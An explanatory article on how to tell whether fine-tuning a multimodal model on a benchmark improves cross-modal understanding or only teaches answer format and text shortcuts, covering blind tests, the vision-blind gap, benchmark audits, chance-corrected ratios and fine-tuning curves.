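# Does Fine-Tuning on a Benchmark Teach Cross-Modal Understanding or Only the Task's Format?

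## What a higher score after fine-tuning can mean

A multimodal model is a language model that takes in images, video or audio as well as text. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and they often fine-tune a model on similar questions before testing it. Fine-tuning is further training, short compared with the model's original training. It usually raises the score, sometimes by a lot. But the score only counts right answers, which a model can reach in several ways, so it is harder to tell what the model learned.

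In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model with about 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions made with the templates of VSI-Bench. This benchmark has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how many of some object there are, how large the room is, or which things appear first. The model's score rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. When the model was tested on the text alone, without the video, its score rose by 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7.

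Nobody can count the objects in a room from the wording of a question, so the model had learned a good deal about VSI-Bench's questions and their usual answers. The 20.4-point gain therefore doesn't measure better video understanding. It is surprisingly hard to tell whether the model had also learned something about interpreting video of rooms.

### What the training does

Most models of this kind have three parts, and *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) is a typical example. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, each a string of numbers describing one patch of the image. A small network called a projector merges neighbouring patches in groups of four and converts each group into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the question together and writes the answer. The language model could already predict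 text well before the encoder was attached, and it will still produce an answer if the image vectors are missing.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on questions paired with the desired answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes SFT as the step "where we teach formatting" and explains that the model is usually trained to predict only the answer, not the prompt. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the answer may be a single letter, such as "B". Training on that item only makes "B" more probable, so the model can learn to rely on anything in the input that helps predict "B", whether it is in the video or in the wording of the options.

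Many experiments leave the original weights unchanged and use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 add-on for it has about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. An add-on this small can still change a model's behaviour a lot. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a gain of 40 points with rank-16 LoRA.

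In each round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. The model is given no answers to imitate. In Lambert's example, the model has to find the sum of the primes below 20, and the program extracts its final answer and compares it with 77. Many set-ups also reward layout. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives half the reward for a correct answer and half for placing exactly one non-empty answer between the required tags, so a wrong answer with the right layout earns half the reward. The paper's method scores each answer relative to the others the model wrote for the same question, so once all of them have the right layout, only correctness affects their relative scores. Neither half of the reward depends on whether the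 model used the image.

It also matters where the training questions come from. Benchmark designers keep training and test questions separate so that a model cannot score by memorising test answers. But most multimodal benchmarks come with only test questions, as Brown and colleagues point out, so anyone who wants to fine-tune has to build a training set. This is easy for VSI-Bench because most of its questions are machine-made. According to *Thinking in Space* (2024), the paper that introduced it, questions for seven of the eight tasks come from stored data about each scene, and only the route-planning questions needed human annotation. Brown and colleagues used the same procedure on different rooms to make training questions for those seven tasks.

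The training set contained none of the test questions, but it had the same templates and the same sorts of rooms, and therefore the same regularities. Holding out a test set does not control for patterns that both splits share. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge about a test during training, as opposed to training on the test data. They consider this practice legitimate but argue that it confounds comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it.

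### Three explanations of a gain

In an invented example, a video pans around a dining room with two chairs, and the question is: *How many chairs are in this room? (A) 5, (B) 2, (C) 7, (D) 4.* The model gets this wrong before fine-tuning and correctly answers B afterwards.

The model may have been able to count the chairs before fine-tuning. It used to reply "there is a pair of chairs by the table", which the scoring program marked as wrong because it looks for a letter. Fine-tuning taught the model to reply with a letter. This is called *format familiarity*, which means the model has learned the form of a benchmark's questions and answers without improving at the skill being tested.

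Brown and colleagues found a mild format effect when they fine-tuned a text-only model on the questions of CV-Bench, another visual benchmark. Before fine-tuning, many of the model's replies began with a word instead of an option letter. The gain from fine-tuning was 13.1 points if those replies received the credit of a random guess and about 18.4 if they counted as wrong, so about five points depended on the scoring rule.

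The effect may be much larger in text-only mathematics models. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning beat the base model by 27 points on average. The lead almost disappeared after they gave every model a short round of reinforcement learning to familiarize it with the task, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained on a stronger model's outputs, kept an advantage. Format may not explain all 27 points, because part of the extra round used the benchmark's own questions, with the model's majority answer treated as correct, and this could have taught the models more than the format.

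The second possibility for the dining room is that the model learned that the answer to a chair question is usually 2. This is a *text shortcut*, a pattern in the wording of questions or options that predicts the right answer without the image, video or audio. Brown and colleagues found such patterns in real benchmarks. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2", and in CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them. The researchers distinguish these patterns from what a model already knows from its original training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. Such knowledge can explain a high score before fine-tuning, but it is a poorer explanation of a rise.

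A higher score can also mean that the model got better at following the video. In that case, it used to count both chairs again when the camera returned to them, and answered 4, but now it keeps track of them. This is a gain in *cross-modal understanding*, the ability to answer by combining evidence from two or more modalities (kinds of input) when no single one is enough. Here the text specifies what to count, and the video shows how many there are.

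The results file shows B in each case. Testing the model on a video of a room with four chairs would reveal whether it relies on the shortcut, because a model that does would still answer B, while one that counts properly would answer D. This test can't distinguish better counting from a newly learned answer format, since both give D. To tell those two apart, someone has to check whether the model's replies from before fine-tuning were right in substance.

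More than one of these explanations can be true at once. From the same 10,000 questions, a model can learn to reply with a letter, learn that 2 is a common answer, and get better at tracking chairs. It can start with "probably 2" and correct that guess using the video. Shin and colleagues note that from a Bayesian point of view this need not be a defect, because the training objective calls for combining a prior with the visual evidence. They see a problem when the questions change and the guess no longer fits, or when the guess determines the answer regardless of the video.

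### The measurements

*Full-input accuracy* is the share of questions a model answers correctly given all of its input, such as the question and the video. *Blind accuracy*, which some papers call text-only accuracy, is the share it answers correctly from the text alone. The *vision-blind gap* is full-input accuracy minus blind accuracy. A *shifted test* is a test set whose images, questions or options come from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

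Shin and colleagues' experiment includes all of these. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 57,000 multiple-choice questions from Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a set of clips with labels such as "moving X left" or "uncovering X". They tested it on other SSv2 clips and on Perception Test, which has different videos and freely written options. Beforehand, they removed the questions in both test sets that the base model could reliably answer without the video.

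| Test set | Model | Full-input accuracy (%) | Blind accuracy (%) | Vision-blind gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | before fine-tuning | 49.1 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| SSv2 | after fine-tuning | 89.6 | 49.8 | 39.8 |
| Perception Test (shifted) | before fine-tuning | 61.1 | 21.3 | 39.8 |
| Perception Test (shifted) | after fine-tuning | 61.1 | 38.3 | 22.8 |

On SSv2, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy by 40.5 points with the video and 30.5 without it, widening the gap by 10 points. The model seems to have learned to get more from the video and also to have picked up a large shortcut. On Perception Test, fine-tuning raised text-only accuracy by 17 points but left full-input accuracy unchanged, so the video now adds much less than it did before. Full-input accuracy alone would have missed this change.

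The gap equals the share of questions that the video turns from wrong to right, minus the share that it turns from right to wrong. A question that the model can answer with or without the video contributes nothing. A model could therefore learn to count chairs and still show a flat gap if it also learned that the answer is usually 2. For LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench, the gap rose from 10.8 to 12.4 points after fine-tuning. This small increase is only weak evidence that the model learned little about video.

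Accuracy also has to be compared with the *chance level*, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. When the number of options varies, Ye and colleagues average 1/k over the questions, where k is the number of options, and set chance at zero for free-form answers. This gives 37.7% on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, so a small model that scored 49.3% with the images was less than 12 points above guessing.

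The floor matters for blind accuracy too. A model that fails to reply with a letter can score below chance, and familiarity with the format alone will raise its score to chance. A rise well above chance requires a shortcut or knowledge the model already had. Shin and colleagues avoid the letter problem by taking the option letter the model rates most probable. Their 19.3% is below chance because they had removed the questions the base model got right. Some of the rise back to chance might have happened whatever the model learned, but this can't explain a score of 49.8%.

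Measuring accuracy only before and after fine-tuning doesn't show how it changed in between. A *fine-tuning curve* plots test accuracy against the number of fine-tuning examples or training steps. When Shin and colleagues varied the size of the training set, blind accuracy was already far above chance at 1,000 questions and kept rising up to the full 57,000.

### Three claims about one result

Ye and colleagues separate three claims about a fine-tuned model: that its score on a visual benchmark rose, that it needs the image to answer, and that it learned from the images during training. People tend to conflate these claims when they conclude from a higher score that the model has become better at seeing.

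Comparing scores on held-out questions before and after fine-tuning is enough to show that the score rose. Removing the images at test time and checking whether accuracy drops shows whether the model needs them. Showing that the model learned from the images during fine-tuning requires a second training run, identical except that the images are blank, and then a comparison of both models on real images.

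In the dining room example, some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the model learned only that the answer is usually 2, its score rose but the other two claims are false. If it learned only to reply with a letter, its score rose and it needs the video, since it can't count the chairs without it. But it could have learned to reply with a letter just as well from 10,000 questions paired with a black screen.

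Ye and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on geometry problems in which a grey rectangle replaced every diagram. When tested with real diagrams, it still showed about half the gain from ordinary training. Learning the format can't explain all of this gain, because the share was about the same on problems where the base model already gave a readable answer. Perhaps the model got better at geometry, which the text of a problem can teach to some extent, and applied that skill to diagrams it could already read. That would be a real improvement, though not in cross-modal understanding.

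LLaVA-Video-7B's score on VSI-Bench rose after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model still scores 12.4 points higher with the video than without it. Neither result shows whether the model learned anything from the training videos, because both come from a model that was trained with them.

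## Checking what can be answered without the image

Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score on VSI-Bench by 18.8 points even when the model was tested without the videos, because the benchmark's text contained patterns it could learn. Anyone who plans to fine-tune on a benchmark can check for this weakness first. The oldest method, called a *partial-input baseline*, is to withhold part of every question and see how well a model still does. Researchers have used it on questions about photographs since the first large dataset of such questions.

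For *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. They told the question writers to stump a "smart robot" and to ask only things that needed the image. A small neural network that read only the question still scored 48.76%, compared with 53.74% when it also had the image. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%. People scored 83.30% with the photographs but 40.81% without them, which was lower than the question-only network. The network had trained on the dataset's answers and could learn which ones were popular, while the people had only common sense. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reported a similar result on a smaller dataset of indoor scenes. The best model scored 19.43% with the images and 17.15% without them, and people guessing without the images scored 7.86%.

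*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined the source of the network's advantage. In VQA, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those that begin "How many". Some of this comes from people writing the questions while looking at the photograph, since hardly anyone asks whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one. Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%.

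To break these patterns, Goyal and colleagues paired each question with a second, similar photograph that has a different answer. A model that reads only the text must give the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong. The balance isn't perfect, since workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions. Still, models trained on the old data did worse on the balanced data. The text-only model's score fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and the score of the best model with access to the images fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. The second drop suggests that a model can rely on text patterns even when it has the image, though some of this drop may occur because the new photographs closely resemble the old ones and are hard to tell apart from them.

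Language researchers found the same problem in text-only data. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). On SNLI, the best-known dataset of this kind, it was right 67.0% of the time, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using "nobody" or "no" to write a contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018).

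Poliak and colleagues distinguished two reasons for such a success: world knowledge, which is arguably part of understanding language, and statistical quirks of the dataset. Brown and colleagues later drew a similar distinction for visual benchmarks.

### What a blind test shows

With today's multimodal models, researchers usually measure blind accuracy without any training. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions with and without the images. Without the images, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0%, but only 9.2% of replies pointed out that a necessary image was missing.

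Some of the right answers in a blind test are luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a blind run on 522 visual reasoning tasks, repeated three times. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts. Many of the 67 were two-way questions, such as whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat. At least one could be guessed from its wording. The question was what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the model answered that it was a flash flood. Repeating the test helps to separate lucky guesses from answers inferred from the wording, but only if the model's guesses vary, because a model that always answers "2" will be right on the same questions every time.

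A solid blind success shows that the text contains a cue, but as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes, it doesn't show that models use the cue when they have the full input. A blind failure is even weaker evidence, because a model that can't answer from the text may learn to with training. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This result shows how much a model can learn to answer from ReXVQA's wording alone. It is weak evidence about radiology, because the radiologists hadn't studied thousands of ReXVQA questions beforehand.

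### Training on the test set

ReXVQA has a public training set, but most multimodal benchmarks don't. Brown and colleagues therefore train on the test questions themselves, in a procedure called the Test-set Stress-Test. The aim is to audit the benchmark, ideally before its release, and nobody uses the resulting model for anything else. The main version works like this:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five groups, called folds.
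2. Fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a language model that takes no images, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on the fifth fold and score each question. For multiple choice, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical answer, it is partial credit that depends on how close the number is.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds held out, until every question has a score from a model that never trained on it.

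If a question has a high score, a model can probably answer it without the image. The average score over all questions measures how much of the benchmark can be answered from the text alone. Brown and colleagues then subtract Qwen2-7B's score without fine-tuning (its *zero-shot* score) to measure what the model learned from the other folds.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | Score after training on the other folds | Difference (points) | GPT-4o, blind accuracy (%) |
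|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |

The differences come from unrounded scores. The GPT-4o column counts right answers, while the Qwen columns mostly average probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable.

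VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate most of their questions from templates, and a model can learn to answer many of them without seeing the image or video. This works much less well on VideoMME, which asks general questions about videos. The most useful comparison is with MMStar, whose designers removed questions that language models could answer blind and then reviewed the rest by hand. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scores about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), so in an ordinary blind test the two would appear equally hard to answer without visual input. Training on the other folds of each benchmark adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions.

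These numbers are approximate. On CV-Bench, the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the procedure or changed the folds. On MMMU, counting correct answers instead of averaging probabilities changes the result from −0.7 to +5.4. These results don't show that MMMU has no learnable patterns, and a stronger model might find more.

Random folds can also put two questions about the same room into different folds, so the model might learn facts about that room. Keeping all questions about a room in one fold lowers the VSI-Bench gain only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what the model learned must apply across rooms. This makes the audit more relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, where the training rooms differ from the test rooms. After such fine-tuning, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 44.7 blind, close to the 42.7 that Qwen2-7B reached in the audit.

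### Knowledge and patterns

MMMU, a set of college-level problems from many subjects, looks odd in the table. GPT-4o answers more than half of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, yet training Qwen2-7B on four-fifths of the questions barely helps it answer the rest.

This is probably because GPT-4o knows the subjects. If a chemistry problem shows a molecule but also names it in the text, a model that knows enough chemistry can answer without the picture. It can't learn that chemistry from several hundred other exam questions, some of them on unrelated subjects like the French Revolution. On VSI-Bench, general knowledge helps little with the counting questions, but a few hundred answered questions are enough for a model to learn that "2" is a good guess. Brown and colleagues found further support in LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal model that comes with language models of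 different sizes. Its blind score on MMMU rises with the size of the language model, while its blind score on VSI-Bench stays flat.

Knowledge from pretraining raises a model's score both before and after fine-tuning, so it adds little to the gain, though it leaves fewer questions on which the image can make a difference. Patterns that the model learns from the benchmark during fine-tuning do add to the gain, even if they have nothing to do with the image. A benchmark with a blind accuracy of 50% before fine-tuning may therefore be safer to fine-tune on than one at chance, if it has fewer of these patterns.

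What a model learns from the benchmark is sometimes hard to separate from what it learned before fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues also built a faster version of the audit, which uses a random forest (a set of simple decision trees) on features such as the name of the object in the question. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that relies on common answers, and nearly all of its success came from the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A language model may well be able to estimate a dishwasher's size before any fine-tuning, and learn from the folds only to give the longest side in centimetres. Under the subtraction, this would still count as something the model learned from the benchmark.

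### Removing the questions that give themselves away

Deleting the questions with the highest scores can backfire, as Gururangan and colleagues had already warned. If someone deletes every SNLI contradiction that contains the word "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a clue that the answer is not a contradiction.

Brown and colleagues' method, Iterative Bias Pruning, deals with this by working in small batches. It scores all the questions, deletes the batch with the highest scores, and reruns the audit on the rest, repeating until it reaches a fixed limit on deletions or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. The loop follows AFLite, an earlier filtering algorithm.

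Any deletion changes the benchmark, so the researchers compare each result with deleting the same number of questions at random. Their main measure is the vision-blind gap of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, which is 12.4 points on the full VSI-Bench. Random deletion should leave this gap unchanged apart from noise. When the method deleted 54% of the questions, treating each question type separately, the gap widened to 14.1 to 14.7 points, compared with 12.2 to 12.4 for random deletion. Another version deleted 19.5% of the questions without separating the types, and the gap stayed at 12.4.

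On MMMU, the researchers expected pruning to achieve little, since the audit had found few patterns there. After they deleted 100 questions, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. This rise could be due to chance, because in the control, 1,000 random deletions of 100 questions each gave gaps from 4.6 to 8.8 points.

Which questions are removed depends heavily on the auditor. In one comparison, the random forest and the language model selected 1,132 distinct questions in total, and only 68 were selected by both, although the two also ranked questions by somewhat different scores. Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B changed about 40% of the questions in the top 1,000.

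The pruned benchmark that Brown and colleagues released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, is not a product of this algorithm. They wrote filters by hand for each question type, using statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. These are the scores of LLaVA-Video-7B on both versions, before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 questions:

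| Test set | Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | with video | 36.7 | 57.1 | +20.4 |
| VSI-Bench | blind | 25.9 | 44.7 | +18.8 |
| VSI-Bench | vision-blind gap | 10.8 | 12.4 | +1.6 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | with video | 31.3 | 48.7 | +17.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | blind | 20.3 | 32.0 | +11.7 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | vision-blind gap | 11.0 | 16.7 | +5.7 |

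Pruning the benchmark lowers the fine-tuned model's blind score by 12.7 points but its score with the video by only 8.4. The gap between the two scores widens to 16.7 points, whereas deleting 54% of the questions at random leaves an average gap of 12.4. So the filters removed many questions that the model was answering from the text. They didn't remove all of them, because fine-tuning still raises the blind score on the pruned benchmark by 11.7 points.

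The effect on other models is less consistent. Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, has a gap of 19.2 points on the original and 26.0 on the pruned version. For five other models, none fine-tuned on the 10,000 questions, the gap changes by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. A score on the pruned version therefore can't substitute for a score on VSI-Bench.

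### Why the blind gain can't simply be subtracted

Subtracting the blind gain from the gain with the video does not reliably measure visual learning, because the result depends on the choice of test questions. For the same model, the difference is 1.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.7 on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

Subtracting the gain without video from the gain with video can hide what a model learned if it learns both to count chairs and to guess "2", because both can fix the same questions. Suppose the model starts with 40 of 100 counting questions right with the video and 25 without it. If counting and guessing each fix the same 20 questions, the scores rise to 60 and 45. Both gains are 20, so their difference is zero even though the model learned to count. Pruning changes the result because it removes many of the questions where the usual answer is correct, so a larger share of the remaining questions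 can be solved only by counting.

Subtraction can also overstate visual learning. Suppose the model could already count but replied in sentences that the scoring program rejected, and fine-tuning taught it only to answer with a letter. With the video, its correct counts now earn credit, and its score rises from 40 to 60. Without the video, it is still guessing, and its score rises from 25 to perhaps 30. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves 15 points, even though fine-tuning taught the model nothing visual.

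The fine-tuned model may answer as many as 45% of VSI-Bench questions correctly both with and without the video. The two scores don't show whether it used the video on those questions. The blind gain is good evidence that the model has learned shortcuts, but it doesn't show how much of the full gain would remain if the shortcuts were removed.

### Correcting for guessing

Blind scores also need an adjustment before they can be compared across benchmarks. A common summary is the blind score divided by the score with the image. For an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Ye and colleagues found a ratio of 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. The image seems to matter equally little on both.

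But this ratio gives credit for guessing, and guessing pays better on BLINK, where many questions have only two options. Ye and colleagues subtract the chance level from both scores first:

*chance-corrected blind retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance)*

Dividing the model's above-chance accuracy without the image by its above-chance accuracy with the image gives the share that survives when the image is removed. On BLINK, where chance is 37.7%, the model scores 40.9% without the image and 49.3% with it. These scores are 3.2 and 11.6 points above chance, which gives a share of 0.27 (from unrounded accuracies). On MathVerse, where chance is 26.0%, the model scores 39.4% without the image and 46.5% with it, or 13.4 and 20.5 points above chance, which gives 0.66. The model therefore needs the image for most of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK, but for only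 about a third of it on MathVerse.

| Benchmark (multiple choice) | With image (%) | Blind (%) | Chance (%) | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.74) |
| MMMU | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
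| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 (−0.42 to 0.34) |

MMVP is a small test of visual details with two options per question. Guessing accounts for all of its raw ratio of 0.76, which would otherwise be alarming.

The corrected ratio becomes unreliable when the model scores close to or below chance. InternVL3-9B scored only 2.6 points above chance on one set of multiple-choice questions, and its ratio was −2.44, with an interval from −18.0 to 6.5. With the image, Gemma-3 scored below chance on the same questions, so its ratio is undefined. The choice of chance level can matter just as much. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ratio is 0.79 if chance is set to zero and −0.26 if it is set to 50%. Anyone who reports this ratio should also report the accuracies and the chance level.

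The ratio also measures something different from the Stress-Test. On MMMU, the 3B model keeps 62% of its above-chance accuracy without the image, but a model can learn little from the other questions. On MMStar, the 3B model keeps none of that accuracy, yet a model can learn about as much from the other questions as on VideoMME. A ratio that is low before fine-tuning may not stay low afterward.

### When the image gives the answer away

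Cross-modal understanding requires using both the image and the question. The tests so far withheld only the image, but a model can also take a shortcut by ignoring the question. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, tested for both shortcuts on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They took the majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models (8, 13 and 34 billion parameters) under four conditions: the normal input, the right question with an image from another item, the right image with a question from another item, and both inputs swapped.

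They preferred swapping inputs to blanking them because models rarely see a blank image or an empty question in training and may respond unpredictably. However, a wrong picture might mislead a model that would otherwise have guessed well.

They judge that only four of the 23 benchmarks require both inputs: MME, POPE, V* and a set of questions about COCO photographs. MME and POPE ask yes-or-no questions with opposite answers about the same image, so a model can't do well from the image alone or by habitually saying "yes". On the other benchmarks, the models score well above chance with at least one input alone. Given only the question, they beat chance by 35 points on AI2D (a set of science diagrams), 26 on GQA and 11 on MMMU.

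The image-only results are more surprising. On MMBench, a broad test of visual abilities, the models beat chance by 41 points even when given the wrong question. They can do this because the right option is often the one that best fits the picture. If the picture shows two species living in symbiosis and one of the options is about symbiosis, a model hardly needs the question. Madaan and colleagues also found this kind of dependence on the image in MMStar and MMMU-Pro, whose designers had used blind tests to remove questions that could be answered from text alone. A blind test can't detect this problem and can even make it look like a strength, because a model that matches options to pictures needs the picture and will show a large vision-blind gap.

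Averages hide some of these shortcuts. On the COCO questions, the text alone gives little advantage overall but a substantial one on questions about relative location. Using a larger model doesn't remove the shortcuts. On MMMU, the 34-billion-parameter model scored higher than the smaller ones with the normal input, but it also scored higher with only the image or only the question.

Running both single-input tests can still miss shortcuts that depend on combining the inputs. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a deliberately broken version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two words together give away the label but neither does alone. For example, A with B means the hypothesis follows, A with F means a contradiction, and A with D means neither. A model that sees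 only one side can't exploit the code words, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues then found a natural version of this in the real SNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the questions that had seemed to need the whole premise. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". The word is useless to a person, but children in SNLI's photographs are often smiling at the camera, so a hypothesis about crying is usually a contradiction.

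## Drawing and reading a fine-tuning curve

An audit like the Test-set Stress-Test estimates how much a model could learn from a benchmark's text. A fine-tuning curve helps show what a multimodal model does learn, and how much data it needs. Researchers first used the idea with text-only models, to explain why a model fails.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Some test sets, called challenge datasets, alter ordinary questions in ways that trip up models but not people. A model may fail on them because it can't handle the alteration, or only because its training data contained nothing like it. To find out which, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, gave models a small dose of challenge examples, at most 1,000 for the language inference datasets, and tested them again on both the challenge test and the original test. Before the dose, the challenge score is well below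 the original score. Afterwards, there are three main possibilities:

1. The gap closes and the original score holds. The original training data probably lacked variety.
2. Neither score changes much. The model can't adapt, which points to a weakness in the model.
3. The original score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one has a shortcut that the other lacks.

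Liu and colleagues tried this on two language inference models, ESIM and a decomposable attention model, which they had trained on MultiNLI, a large dataset. One challenge dataset adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which lowers, or by chance raises, the proportion of its words that also appear in the premise. Another adds "and false is not true", because models tend to take "not" as a sign of contradiction. On both, ESIM needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap, and it kept its original score. Those 100 examples equal less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, but they are probably enough for a model to learn to ignore a stock phrase.

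Neither model closed much of the gap on spelling errors, and a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter did no better.

The numerical reasoning dataset has pairs such as a premise about 350 pounds of cement and a hypothesis about "less than 750 pounds". ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the attention model with 750, but both got much worse on the original test. It seemed unlikely that a model had learned arithmetic from so few examples, so the researchers looked for an easier route. They found three rules:

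- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
- If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
- If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

Together, the rules classify 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs correctly, or 82%, without using any numbers in the text. Guessing would get a third right. The rules would also explain the lower score on the original test, since in ordinary text a hypothesis containing "more than" is not especially likely to be neutral.

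The method has limits, some of which Liu and colleagues point out. It needs a reasonably even spread of answers. In a challenge dataset about antonyms, the answer is always "contradiction", so a model can close the gap by giving that answer every time. The number of fine-tuning examples can also change the conclusion, which is why Liu and colleagues tried several sizes.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection in *Diversify Your Datasets*. When the fine-tuning and test examples come from the same source, a model can succeed by learning the dataset instead of the phenomenon. They generated number problems in which, for example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2, and varied the range of the numbers between training and test. A BERT model fine-tuned on one range failed to generalize to another. The original procedure could have missed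 this failure, so it needs an additional test on data that differs systematically from the fine-tuning examples.

*Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) applied inoculation to a task with two inputs, a table and a sentence about it, which makes it closer to the multimodal case. The researchers edited sentences so that the right answer flipped, and fine-tuned on 100, 200 and 300 edited pairs. On flipped pairs from the test set, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.9% with the first 100 and then stayed flat, while accuracy on the original test fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. On flipped pairs made from the original training set, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 79.3%. This gain was about four times the gain on flipped test pairs, so measuring only the training-set pairs would have greatly overstated how well the fine-tuning worked.

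### Running the experiment

For a benchmark with 10,000 training questions, sensible sizes are 0, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. The curve often changes fastest at the start, so equal steps of 2,000 would miss most of the early part. The point at zero is the model before fine-tuning, tested with the same prompt and scoring program as the other points.

The training sets should be nested, with each containing all the smaller ones, as in both of the inoculation studies. If the sets are drawn independently, the 1,000-question set might give better results than the 300-question set only because its questions happened to be more useful. But with nesting, an unrepresentative first 100 questions would affect every point on the curve. Drawing a new nested series for each repetition solves this problem.

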